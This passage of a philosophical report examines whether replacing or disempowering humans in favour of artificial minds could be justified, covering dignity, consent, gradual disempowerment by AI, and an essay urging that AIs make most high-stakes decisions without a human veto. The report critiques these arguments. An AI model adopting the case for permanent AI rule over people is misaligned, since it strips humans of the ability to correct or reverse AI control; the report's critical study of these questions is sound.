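Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, rejected the view of individuals as receptacles for experiences. He compared individuals to cups and said that utilitarians value the sweet or bitter contents but not the cup itself. Regan held that all individuals whose lives can go well or badly for them have equal value of their own, and that this value is not the sum of their experiences. Singer's caution about the receptacle image does not answer this objection, because even if pleasure always needs somebody to feel it,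 that is no reason to keep a particular individual when another would do as well.

Regan's view of the animals he had in mind is close to the view of people that this report calls dignity. McMahan thinks that some beings are replaceable, including newborn infants in certain circumstances, because they have only faint psychological connections to their own future. Anyone who counts infants as persons with full dignity has to disagree. For persons in his sense, those who are self-conscious and to some degree rational, McMahan rejects utilitarianism. Under it, a large enough number of better-off newcomers would outweigh the reason not to kill such a person, even if that reason is far stronger than the reason to create one. He instead favours constraints on harming and killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it, a conclusion that a Kantian would welcome.

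### Killing everyone to make room

The same difficulty arises with removing the whole population at once. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering, have long objected that it would require anyone who could painlessly kill everybody to do so, because the dead do not suffer. Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that the ordinary utilitarians who often make this objection face a similar one. He is comparing the theories and doesn't recommend killing anyone.

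In a case Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all human beings, or all sentient life on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose existence would make the sum of future wellbeing greater, perhaps only slightly. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right. In Suboptimal Paradise, everyone already lives without any suffering, yet the theory still implies that it would be right to kill and replace them for a slightly larger total. Dale Jamieson described a "Replacement Argument" of this kind in 1984. Knutsson notes that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

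Utilitarians can reply that the result is less shocking than it sounds. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity giving way to wiser and happier beings, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing everyone to achieve this. He may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind, which would be case B. Knutsson adds that the killings we find easiest to excuse prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder a bystander, and that producing extra happiness is a much weaker excuse.

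A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never turn out for the best. The attempt might fail, the machines might suffer, and utilitarians who threatened other people's lives would lose the cooperation they need for their other aims. Knutsson accepts that these tactical reasons are strong, but he can imagine an agent becoming confident enough that an advanced AI would act on the right values. In any case, the reply makes the wrongness of the killing depend on the odds of success, which implies that the victims would have no complaint if the plan were sure to work.

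Other utilitarians point out that people do the most good by acquiring a firm disposition against killing rather than by calculating. Knutsson answers that on their theory the killing would still be the right act, even if a well-trained person could not bring herself to do it. A different disposition might be best for a president or a dictator, who could one day have the choice. A contributor to the forum thread *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* suggested that convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to abstaining. In the same thread, Knutsson imagined a totalitarian ruler with the technology to replace everyone except some like-minded allies. If this ruler never made such a commitment, it is unclear why a utilitarian should expect him to make one now.

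### Three readings of dignity

Someone who believes in human dignity wants to say that case A would be wrong even if it went exactly as planned. There are three common ways to understand how strong that objection is.

On the absolute reading, nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. On the threshold reading, the same prohibition holds unless following it would be catastrophic, so one may not kill someone to save two or twenty others, but perhaps may to save a million. On the weighted reading, a person's wellbeing counts for much more than other wellbeing, but we still add up all wellbeing, with no separate prohibition on killing.

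The weighted reading appeals to people who are used to comparing harms and benefits, because it seems to take dignity seriously while still allowing wellbeing to be added up. In case A, as described earlier, there are 8 billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each and a trillion artificial minds with 1 each. If each existing person's wellbeing counts a thousandfold, the people's total rises from 400 billion to 400 trillion, far above the minds' total of 1 trillion. But more than 400 trillion such minds would still outweigh the people.

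A larger weight only raises the number of minds at which the totals are equal, and for any finite weight some number of minds is large enough. With a weight of a thousand, the totals are equal at 400 trillion minds, or at 800 trillion if the minus 50 per person for terror and pain is also multiplied by a thousand. With a weight of a million, and leaving the pain aside, the planners need just over 400 quadrillion. At a weight of a thousand, again without the pain, the resources that sustain one person would have to run more than 50,000 minds, which engineers might treat as a target for the next generation of chips.

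The weight also gives odd results. When only people are involved, it cancels out because everyone's wellbeing carries the same weight, so a surgeon would still have to kill one healthy patient to save two. It also magnifies trivial pleasures, so that one person's mild enjoyment of an ice cream would count for more than the same enjoyment in nine hundred artificial minds.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) compares a billion people with deeply fulfilled lives to a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living, and thinks utilitarians would have to prefer the AIs. To avoid this conclusion, he proposes multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to the existing community, roughly how much of that community's shared history, relationships and projects it carries. Mass-produced AIs carry very little of this and split the credit for whatever they have in common, so making more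 of them adds almost nothing to the weighted total.

The numbers above therefore do not refute his proposal, because his weights shrink as the copies multiply. But the proposal still protects people only through their place in a sum, and the formula tracks a pattern that they happen to carry. An AI that had lived in a town for thirty years might carry more of that pattern than a recluse who had just moved there, and it would then count for more if the two were equally happy.

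The threshold reading does better, provided that the threshold doesn't count the happiness of newly created beings. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only when nothing else will save a million lives. Case A never qualifies, because the killing saves nobody. But if a million lives' worth of wellbeing from any source is enough, the threshold works like a weight of a million. At 50 per life, the planners would need 50 million for each person killed, or 400 quadrillion for 8 billion people, which is the same total they needed with that weight.

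McMahan seems to allow this. He thinks that no constraint is absolute and that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, but he is satisfied if those conditions never arise in practice. That is less reassuring now that people can suggest where so many happy beings might come from. A safer position counts only rescue from disaster towards the threshold for overriding a constraint. Creating happy beings would not count, because a mind that nobody has built is not in danger the way a person in a burning house is.

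Applied to four choices, the readings give these answers, with the threshold set at a million lives rescued:

| | Kill one person to save two | Case A with a trillion minds | Case A with a quadrillion minds | Kill one person to save everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute constraint | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Threshold, counting only rescue | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
| Thousandfold weight | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

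Any threshold is arbitrary in the sense that nothing special happens between 999,999 lives and a million. Some people object to thresholds for this reason, but no particular hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, and we can still tell the two apart. The absolute reading has a more serious problem, which is shown in the last column.

### The hijacked aircraft

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether a state may kill innocent people to save a greater number, and struck down a law that two hijackings had prompted. On 11 September 2001, terrorists flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and more than 3,000 people died. On 5 January 2003, an armed man seized a small aircraft and circled above Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a telephone call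 to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. The man, who turned out to be confused and acting alone, landed after he was allowed the call.

Two years later Germany passed the Aviation Security Act. If hijackers seemed likely to use an aircraft as a weapon, air force pilots were to warn and try to redirect it, then force it off course or fire warning shots. If this failed and nothing else could prevent the attack, section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order them to shoot the aircraft down. According to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006), President Horst Köhler signed the bill but urged the court to review it.

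Six people who often flew complained that the law let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The court agreed to hear them because it could not reasonably expect them to wait until they were on a plane to which the law applied.

The judges started from the principle that the state must not turn a person into a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can no longer control what happens to them, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. If the air force shoots the plane down, the judges reasoned, the state also treats them "as mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". By deciding whether they live without consulting them, it denies them the value that belongs to every human being.

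The court then rejected several arguments for the law. The judges called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane accept the risk that the state may shoot it down. They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short it is likely to be, and nobody on the ground can usually be sure that the passengers will die. A pilots' association had told them that an interceptor can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' intentions can generally only be guessed until the end. Finally, the judges refused to regard the people on board as part of the weapon, because doing so treats human beings as parts of a thing.

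The judges took most seriously the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. They accepted that the state has this duty and wide discretion in how to fulfil it, but said that it may use only means that the constitution allows. The passengers also have a right to the state's protection.

The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that carries only attackers or has nobody on board. Attackers have chosen what they are doing and can stop at any moment, so a state that holds them responsible treats them as persons.

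The judgment has limits as a precedent. The court also found that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this kind of emergency, so the provision would have failed even if only hijackers were at risk. The judges considered only what a statute may authorise outside war. They did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the community and its legal order.

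Case A is nevertheless much harder to defend than the German law. The air force would have been trying to save people who were already alive and in danger, and the passengers probably had only minutes left. The planners of case A would kill people with decades ahead of them without saving anyone.

The court's idea of treating someone as an object is broader than using them as a means. It covers anyone whom the state decides to destroy, without giving them a say, because they are in the way. Shooting down the plane would work just as well if the passengers weren't on it, so the air force arguably doesn't use them as a means. The planners in case A likewise want the land and the electricity and have no use for the people. If dignity forbade only using people, it might permit both plans.

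### Killing a few to stop the killing of many

Suppose a group is about to release a virus that will kill all 8 billion people to make room for artificial minds. It is certainly permissible to kill the plotters if nothing else will stop them. But suppose the only missile that can reach the laboratory in time will also kill a cleaner who knows nothing of the plan. Or suppose the plotters offer to give up if somebody executes a particular innocent woman. If killing her violates dignity once and releasing the virus violates it 8 billion times, refusing to kill her seems perverse.

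Minimising deaths can look attractive even when nobody is threatening anyone. John Harris once proposed a survival lottery, in which doctors would kill randomly chosen people and use their organs to save patients who each need one. Singer observes in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* that if one body can save four or five patients, refusing to join looks imprudent at first glance, because members would have a better chance of reaching old age. The lottery minimises deaths, but the choice about the innocent woman is harder because the killing there would minimise killings.

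Robert Nozick gave the best-known answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pointed out that one could treat respect for rights as a goal, and violate some rights whenever that would reduce total violations. He called this a utilitarianism of rights. One could instead treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations.

Nozick preferred the second and based it on Kant's rule about ends and means. A man who goes to the dentist has both the pain and the better teeth. When somebody sacrifices one person for others, the person who dies gets nothing in return, because there are only separate people and no larger being who has both the loss and the gain.

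In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked how, if violations are so terrible, it can be rational to forbid an act that would lead to fewer of them. How terrible they are doesn't explain the prohibition, because it is equally a reason to want fewer.

Frances Kamm replies that we should consider what people are entitled to as well as what happens to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five other killings, then everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill to prevent more killings. If it is impermissible, everyone has the higher standing of being inviolable. More people may die as a result, but their deaths do not lower anyone's standing, which depends on what others are permitted to do, not on what they actually do.

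Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected that people might have a different kind of high standing, as beings whose danger nobody may ignore. Refusing to kill one person to save five would then slight the five. It is not obvious why being inviolable should be the higher standing. The prohibition on killing the one fits the definition of dignity used here more closely, because someone who kills her to save the five treats her as having an equivalent. But that will not persuade a person who doubts the definition.

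Case A does not depend on how this dispute ends. The puzzle arises only when committing one violation would prevent others, and the planners of case A would not be preventing any. Someone could think it right to execute the innocent woman to save 8 billion people and still hold that nobody may kill her to make room for artificial minds.

Even many who believe in an absolute ban would allow the missile, because they see the cleaner's death as a foreseen side effect and not part of the plan. The German judges rejected killing innocent people to save others for hijacked aircraft, but they left undecided whether this also applies to an attack on a whole community, which a plot to kill everyone resembles. Nozick declined to say whether side constraints may be broken to prevent a moral catastrophe.

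### Adding dignity to the sum

People who set out to respect dignity often end up counting it as one more benefit. Suppose an official assessing case A draws up a table with columns for happiness and knowledge. A colleague points out that she has forgotten dignity, so she adds a column for it and gives every living person a high score. She then realizes that the artificial minds may be persons too, in which case each of them deserves the same score. Because there will be a trillion of them, the option of killing 8 billion people gets the highest total for dignity.

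Her mistake was to add the column, which turns dignity from a constraint into a good to produce. A quick way to check for this mistake in someone else's reasoning is to ask whether they would change their mind about the killing if there were ten times as many successors. If they would, they are counting dignity as part of the total to be maximized.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes a related objection to judging actions by how far they satisfy people's preferences overall, a habit he finds common among AI scientists. He asks why one should not feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans would enjoy the show. Giving the Christians' preferences a thousand times more weight would not rule this out, because a large enough audience could still outweigh them. Tasioulas thinks of rights as limits on what others may do to a person.

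He also argues that there is often no common scale for ranking different values. A student choosing between teaching and surgery may find that neither career is better overall, and may reasonably choose either. This is a good reason to distrust the official's table, but it does not by itself rule out case A. If dignity and happiness were merely impossible to compare, case A might be one of several reasonable choices, as surgery is for the student. Ruling it out requires the further claim that no one is entitled to kill people to make room for others.

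## Whose consent would be needed, and what would count as consent

An operation that would be treatment at a patient's request is a crime if a surgeon performs it against her will. Consent can make as large a difference to a proposal to replace people. The planners in case A never ask for it, whereas case B depends entirely on it, since everyone alive agrees to have no children. Whether their agreement makes case B acceptable depends on why consent matters and what counts as giving it.

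### Why dignity makes consent matter

Kant wrote that a dishonest borrower wrongs the lender because the lender cannot possibly agree to the scheme. The philosopher Onora O'Neill built on this remark in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), where she argued that we use someone merely as a means when we act on a plan that they could not in principle agree to. Deception rules out agreement because the victim does not know what the plan is, and coercion rules it out because the victim cannot refuse. O'Neill put less trust in a "yes" by itself, since patients sign forms they have not understood and employees go along with things because the boss can dismiss them.

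Pauline Kleingeld gives actual consent a larger role. In "How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'" (2020), she holds that we use a person merely as a means if we use them for our own ends without making it a matter of principle to do so only with their actual consent. The consent must be genuine and cover the particular use. On this account, a doctor who enters a patient in a drug trial, and would have done so whatever she said, uses her merely as a means even if she agreed. A government that held a referendum on replacing people but meant to go ahead regardless of the result would have the same attitude to its voters.

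Neither account fully covers case A, because its planners have no use for the people they remove. But dignity gives a broader reason to ask for their consent. If no larger total can justify sacrificing a person's life, somebody must have the right to decide what happens to it, and if her dignity comes from her capacity to govern herself, she should be the one to decide. That right doesn't extend to everything that affects her. A man who is sad that his neighbours don't want children can't veto their decision, because it concerns their bodies and not his.

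### Actual and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is agreement that the affected person gives when she is informed and free to refuse. Hypothetical consent is agreement that she would give, or could not reasonably refuse to give, under stated conditions. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when an ambulance brings in an unconscious cyclist. They assume he would want them to operate, but they stop if he wakes up and tells them to.

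Some philosophers give hypothetical consent a much larger role. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit defended a consent principle: it is wrong to treat people in any way they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to choose. He imagined a rescuer who can save either one trapped person's life or another's leg. The second person could rationally refuse to lose his leg, but he could also rationally agree, which is all the principle requires.

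This makes the principle permissive about case A. Parfit thought that a person can have sufficient reason to give up her life to save several strangers. If creating a trillion happy minds is also a very great good, as the total view implies, then she could rationally agree to die for that, and the principle would not condemn killing her even after she had refused. Parfit did not mean the principle to be the only moral one, and he allowed that some acts are wrong because the people affected do not actually consent. Without that appeal to actual consent, the principle rules out killing her only if creating happy beings would not give her sufficient reason to die.

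T. M. Scanlon's test protects her better. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare individual people's objections without adding them up. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him at once is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's annoyance comes close to what Jones is suffering, so the station should interrupt the broadcast, however many people are watching.

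A woman facing death or forced sterilisation in case A has an objection at least as strong as Jones's. No single artificial mind could match it by objecting that it would otherwise miss a pleasant life, and a trillion such minds could not combine their objections to outweigh hers. Scanlon's view therefore supports the verdict that a believer in dignity wants, without anyone having to ask the woman whether she consents.

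Case C separates actual from hypothetical consent more sharply. By definition, nobody asked the people in it, so they did not actually consent. But if the AI systems governed well and everyone were healthier and safer than before, people could rationally agree to that, so Parfit's principle would allow it. The result of Scanlon's test depends largely on the alternatives. People could reasonably reject a principle that lets a few companies transfer everyone's political power without asking, because asking is a small burden compared with what people stand to lose. Their objection would be weaker if the only alternative were a war that would kill most of them.

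Case B easily passes both tests, because nobody could reasonably insist that other people have children. In case D, if uploads are only copies, a patient who signs up for uploading has not agreed to what happens to her. Parfit's test assumes that she knows the relevant facts, but philosophers disagree about the fact that matters most to her, whether she would survive.

Hypothetical consent is therefore useful mainly for people who cannot answer. Once someone has answered, others should not overrule her by appealing to a theory about what she could have said, just as the doctors should stop operating on the cyclist once he tells them to.

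### Eight thousand refusals

Actual consent from everyone is harder to get than it sounds. Suppose support for case B is so strong that each of 8 billion people has only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. The expected number of refusals is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of 8 billion. That is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or one in a number with 3,475 digits. For an even chance of unanimous consent, each person's chance of refusing would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

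People do not decide independently, because they listen to their families, priests and governments. This leaves the expected number of refusers at 8,000 but can greatly change the odds of unanimity. If humanity consisted of 8,000 blocs of a million people, each following a leader with a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 99.2%. In the rare case that a leader did refuse, a million people would refuse together. But this near-certain unanimity would mean only that 8,000 leaders had agreed, and each person's answer counts for less as consent the more people copy one another.

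Assuming that only one person in a million would refuse is also far too favorable to the proposal. The Amish of North America, who have large families for religious reasons, number about 400,000, fifty times the refusals expected at that rate. Some people could not even be asked. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, drive off visitors, and nobody outside the island speaks their language. If case B needs the informed agreement of everyone alive, it will not happen.

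Unanimous consent is too much to require for a railway, which has to run somewhere and would never be built if everyone had to agree. Parfit rejected the idea that everyone has a veto over how others treat them, because in many situations somebody will object whatever one does. But having children does not require a common decision in the same way. The 8,000 can have children while everyone else does not, and nobody is overruled.

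The refusers would still suffer a real loss. A town of 8,000 people can support a school but not a university hospital, and the refusers would come to depend on the artificial heirs for most of what a large society provides. But villagers who move to the city do not usually wrong those who stay, even if the village shop closes as a result. The refusers would have a stronger complaint if the heirs took their farmland or made medicine conditional on sterilisation, since that would be a slower version of case A.

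### What a majority may decide

Some matters do need a common decision. A country needs one rule about which side of the road to drive on and one set of tax laws. Majority voting is a fair way to settle such things because everyone's vote counts the same and the losers can try again. But winning a vote does not give the majority general authority over the minority. If a majority votes to kill the minority, or to take away its votes for good, the minority loses one of the main reasons to accept the result, because it cannot try again.

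Majorities have sometimes claimed this kind of authority. Virginia's elected legislators passed a law in 1924 that let the state sterilise people it considered feeble-minded. The US Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and the state sterilised Carrie Buck, a young woman who had been placed in an institution after becoming pregnant. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, which was wrong even though the procedure was democratic at every stage.

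West Germany's Basic Law was meant to put some questions beyond the reach of any majority. Article 79(3) prohibits constitutional amendments that affect the principles of Article 1, including the inviolability of human dignity. The German parliament therefore could not make case A lawful by amending the constitution, however large the majority.

Majorities may still decide many things, such as whether to tax data centres, forbid companies to build certain systems, or let software run the trains and advise ministers. People who dislike the decision are not wronged just because they lost. But a majority may not decide to kill or sterilise anyone, or to force anyone to enter a scanner. Its members may alter themselves if they want to, but people who stay as they are keep their citizenship and property.

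The permanent transfer of government to AI systems lies between these. It physically injures no one, and people have to govern collectively. But a majority that gives away power permanently gives away more than its own share, because the minority and every later majority lose the chance to reverse the decision. That includes a later majority of the same people who have changed their minds. A transfer that voters could cancel at the next election would be much easier to justify.

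### Children and others who cannot agree

Roughly three in ten people alive are under eighteen. A seven-year-old may say she never wants a baby, but nobody would hold her to it at thirty, and her parents cannot make the promise for her.

When someone cannot decide, courts and doctors generally rely on one of two standards. If an old man with advanced dementia once had firm views about hospitals, his representative can try to choose as he would have chosen. This is impossible for a newborn, who has never had any views, so her representative has to choose what is best for her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg added a restriction in 1980. He argued that a child has rights that adults must hold in trust until she can exercise them, which he called a right to an open future. Her parents have to decide about vaccination while she is young, but they should leave her any decision that can wait until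 she is old enough to make it, such as whether to have children.

For case B, this means one worldwide agreement would never be enough. A girl born on the day everyone signs could still have a child more than forty years later, so the agreement would have to stay open to her for decades. She would also have to be free to leave it without losing her home or income. For case D, it means parents may consent to an implant that treats their daughter's epilepsy but not to uploading her, unless perhaps she is dying and nothing else offers hope.

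Case C cannot wait in the same way, because children grow up under whatever government exists. The best adults can do for them is keep the arrangement reversible. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never be able to vote on such a question, so reversibility does not protect them enough. They also need advocates who can object on their behalf but cannot sign away their lives or bodies for someone else's benefit.

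### Whether dignity can be waived

Even informed adults may not be able to consent to everything. The best-known legal test concerns Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman who is 1.14 metres tall. In 1991 he earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him, in protective clothing, onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one such show at a local discotheque. An administrative court in Versailles annulled the ban, and the town appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

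The Conseil d'État sided with the mayor on 27 October 1995. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have a duty to maintain. In the court's view, throwing a disabled man as a projectile violated that dignity, even though he took part freely, for pay and with safety precautions.

Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that France's ban on dwarf-throwing discriminated against him. He argued that the work did not violate his dignity, because dignity consists in having a job and jobs for people with dwarfism were scarce. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Committee found no discrimination. It reasoned that the ban affected only people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary to protect public order. The Committee did not rule on whether people can generally waive their dignity.

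Wackenheim and the court disagreed about what dignity is for. The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish dignity as empowerment, which supports a person's own choices, from dignity as a constraint on those choices. On the first view, Wackenheim had the right to decide whether being thrown degraded him, and the mayor insulted him by deciding for him. On the second, nobody may treat a human being as a missile, even with his permission, which cannot reduce his worth.

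A reader can accept the definition of dignity used here and still side with Wackenheim. People cannot give away their inherent worth, but the protections that come with it often depend on what they want. A boxer who agrees to be hit in a match still has a right not to be hit in the street. There may have been good reasons for the ban, for instance if the shows encouraged drunk people to pick up other small people without their consent. Those reasons would concern other people's safety and leave Wackenheim's authority over himself intact.

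If dignity is a power to choose, cases B and D are acceptable for everyone who really agrees, and a volunteer might even be within her rights to die so that an artificial mind could have her electricity. If dignity is a limit on choice, she may not do this and nobody may help her. Kant, who condemned suicide, would have agreed. Neither reading gives much reason to object to childlessness, which monks and nuns have chosen for centuries without being thought degraded. The philosopher Hans Jonas would still have rejected case B, because he held that even unanimous consent could not justify ending humanity.

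A waiver that permanently gives up the freedom to choose should trouble both sides. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave a person's choices alone out of respect for his freedom, but this choice would end that freedom. The same reasoning applies to a people that votes never to vote again. Someone who values dignity as a power to choose therefore has a reason to be suspicious of any such waiver.

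### Losing power without a vote

In case C, nobody votes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how this could happen. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to what people want, and the losses reinforce each other. Firms that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit machines, and a state funded by those firms has less to fear from its citizens. This could happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying an order, and people may end up unable to regain the influence they have lost.

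The paper illustrates its argument with historical examples but does not try to measure how fast this is happening. Its mechanism is familiar from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers need little tax from their subjects and often give them little attention. It is less certain that the process would run to completion, since voters who notice it could pass laws to stop it while their votes still count.

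Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that Dean Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any competitor that still employs people. If the firm's human managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Ball, who works at OpenAI, warns that people could end up with an outcome they dislike even if they made wise decisions at every step.

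Even if every step was voluntary, people who took no part can have grounds to complain about the result. Nozick defended a principle for property, roughly that nobody can complain if every step was voluntary. If a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, he ends up much richer than they are, and Nozick saw no injustice in it, since the fans gave him only what was theirs to give. The managers in Ball's example also hand over only their own firm, but when enough firms have done so, people who never owned any of them lose their bargaining power and perhaps their political influence, which the managers had no right to give away.

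### The case for handing over decisions

Other writers openly want AI systems to take charge. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger and self-described utilitarian, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The research group Forethought published the essay as a personal guest post. The blogger would hand over power only to systems that are good at philosophy, are willing to revise their values and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. There must also be strong evidence that they are not scheming.

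The essay gives three answers to the complaint that handing over power would disenfranchise people. One is that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. On this view, a good way to hand over power is to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote us. But even if digital minds deserve those rights, a company that could produce a million voters overnight could control elections. Somebody would have to decide who may create new voters, and the people living at the time would want a say in that.

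A second answer is a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs manage the rest of the universe. This is the most attractive part of the proposal for someone who believes in human dignity, because people would keep control of the decisions that directly affect their lives. They would still need some assurance that their far more powerful neighbours would respect the border in a thousand years.

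Finally, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that voting may matter only because it leads to good decisions. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, and we don't let children vote. If a handover would benefit billions of beings for every human who loses a say, the loss is worth it, just as it would be right to disenfranchise one person to prevent a war that would destroy a continent.

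The war is a case of rescue, and even a strict believer in constraints might accept it. Some of the billions would also need rescue if they were digital minds that were going to exist anyway and suffer under human rule. But much of the value hoped for in the essay would come from creating enormous numbers of happy minds, which is not rescue. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because children are excluded only for a time and can vote at eighteen to change the rules they grew up under. After a permanent handover, adults would have the standing of children but would never get that chance.

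Bentham's Bulldog also compares the handover to electing representatives. Voters can dismiss their representatives, so the comparison works only if people can dismiss the AIs. The essay recommends a legal process for taking power back, at least if the handover comes early. But it also rejects a human veto, which it likens to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to oppose the most important moral decisions, so if they could cancel the arrangement whenever they strongly disagreed, they would probably do so just when, on this view, it was doing the most good. If they could not cancel it, it would have their consent only at the start.

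This relies on an appeal to hypothetical consent. If you would refuse a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason not to drink it now. The essay argues that, in the same way, you have reason to pursue whatever you would care about after ideal reflection. This may be good advice to the person about to drink, but it does not authorise somebody else to decide what she would want if she were wiser and impose it on her. Chess is a poor comparison here because both players already agree on what counts as winning.

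Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article about judges, doctors and citizens, that even a machine that always decided correctly might take something from people. A defendant who receives a life sentence is owed a judge who understands what that means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka thinks that outsourcing such decisions fails to respect the person they concern and degrades those who outsource them by weakening their capacity to run their own society. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

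The argument is more convincing about judges than about doctors, since many patients would gladly give up a sympathetic doctor for a correct diagnosis. Treating access to a human decision-maker as a right deals with this, because a patient can waive it. It also suggests that any handover should, at a minimum, let each person insist on a human being for decisions about her.

### Teslo's objection

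When the writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, she was surprised by how calmly people there discussed giving up control. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome but feared that the alternative was that everyone would die. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most of humanity would get to consent to it.

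Teslo's objection is more about self-determination than welfare. She grants that people might be comfortable, but objects that they would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. One of her examples is an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people have established "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. It is also unclear who "our" refers to. If it means a few hundred engineers, their satisfaction would not amount to the consent of 8 billion people.

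A defender of the handover could answer that people have never controlled the direction of their civilisation. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and a farmer in Bolivia has no influence over the American central bank. This is true, so most people would lose less than it sounds. But the farmer can vote in Bolivia, strike, emigrate or join a revolution, and rulers have often had to give way to people with no more power than that.

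Several prominent people in the industry also reject the handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay" with it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi cites similar statements by the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, but thinks that the laboratories have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, people would need to consent before it is built, because afterwards there may be little left for them to decide.

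### What people say when someone asks them

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes public agreement a condition of building superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the signatories want its development prohibited until there is both broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. In the organisers' announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future.

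The statement does not specify which public has to agree or how large a majority would be strong enough. An ordinary democratic majority is a reasonable standard for deciding whether companies may build something, but it would not be enough to authorize what a superintelligent system might then do to the people who voted against it.

Even majority consent seems far off in the United States at present. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Of these people, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another study, in which over half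 of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

Younger people may be more willing. According to Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 41% of voters under 40 would support such a transfer and 49% would oppose it. Beliefnet reports that the survey sampled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 and that the proposal would give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. In the same survey, 36% would let such a system determine people's individual rights. The proposal did not make clear whether voters could later take the power back, and knowing this might have changed many answers.

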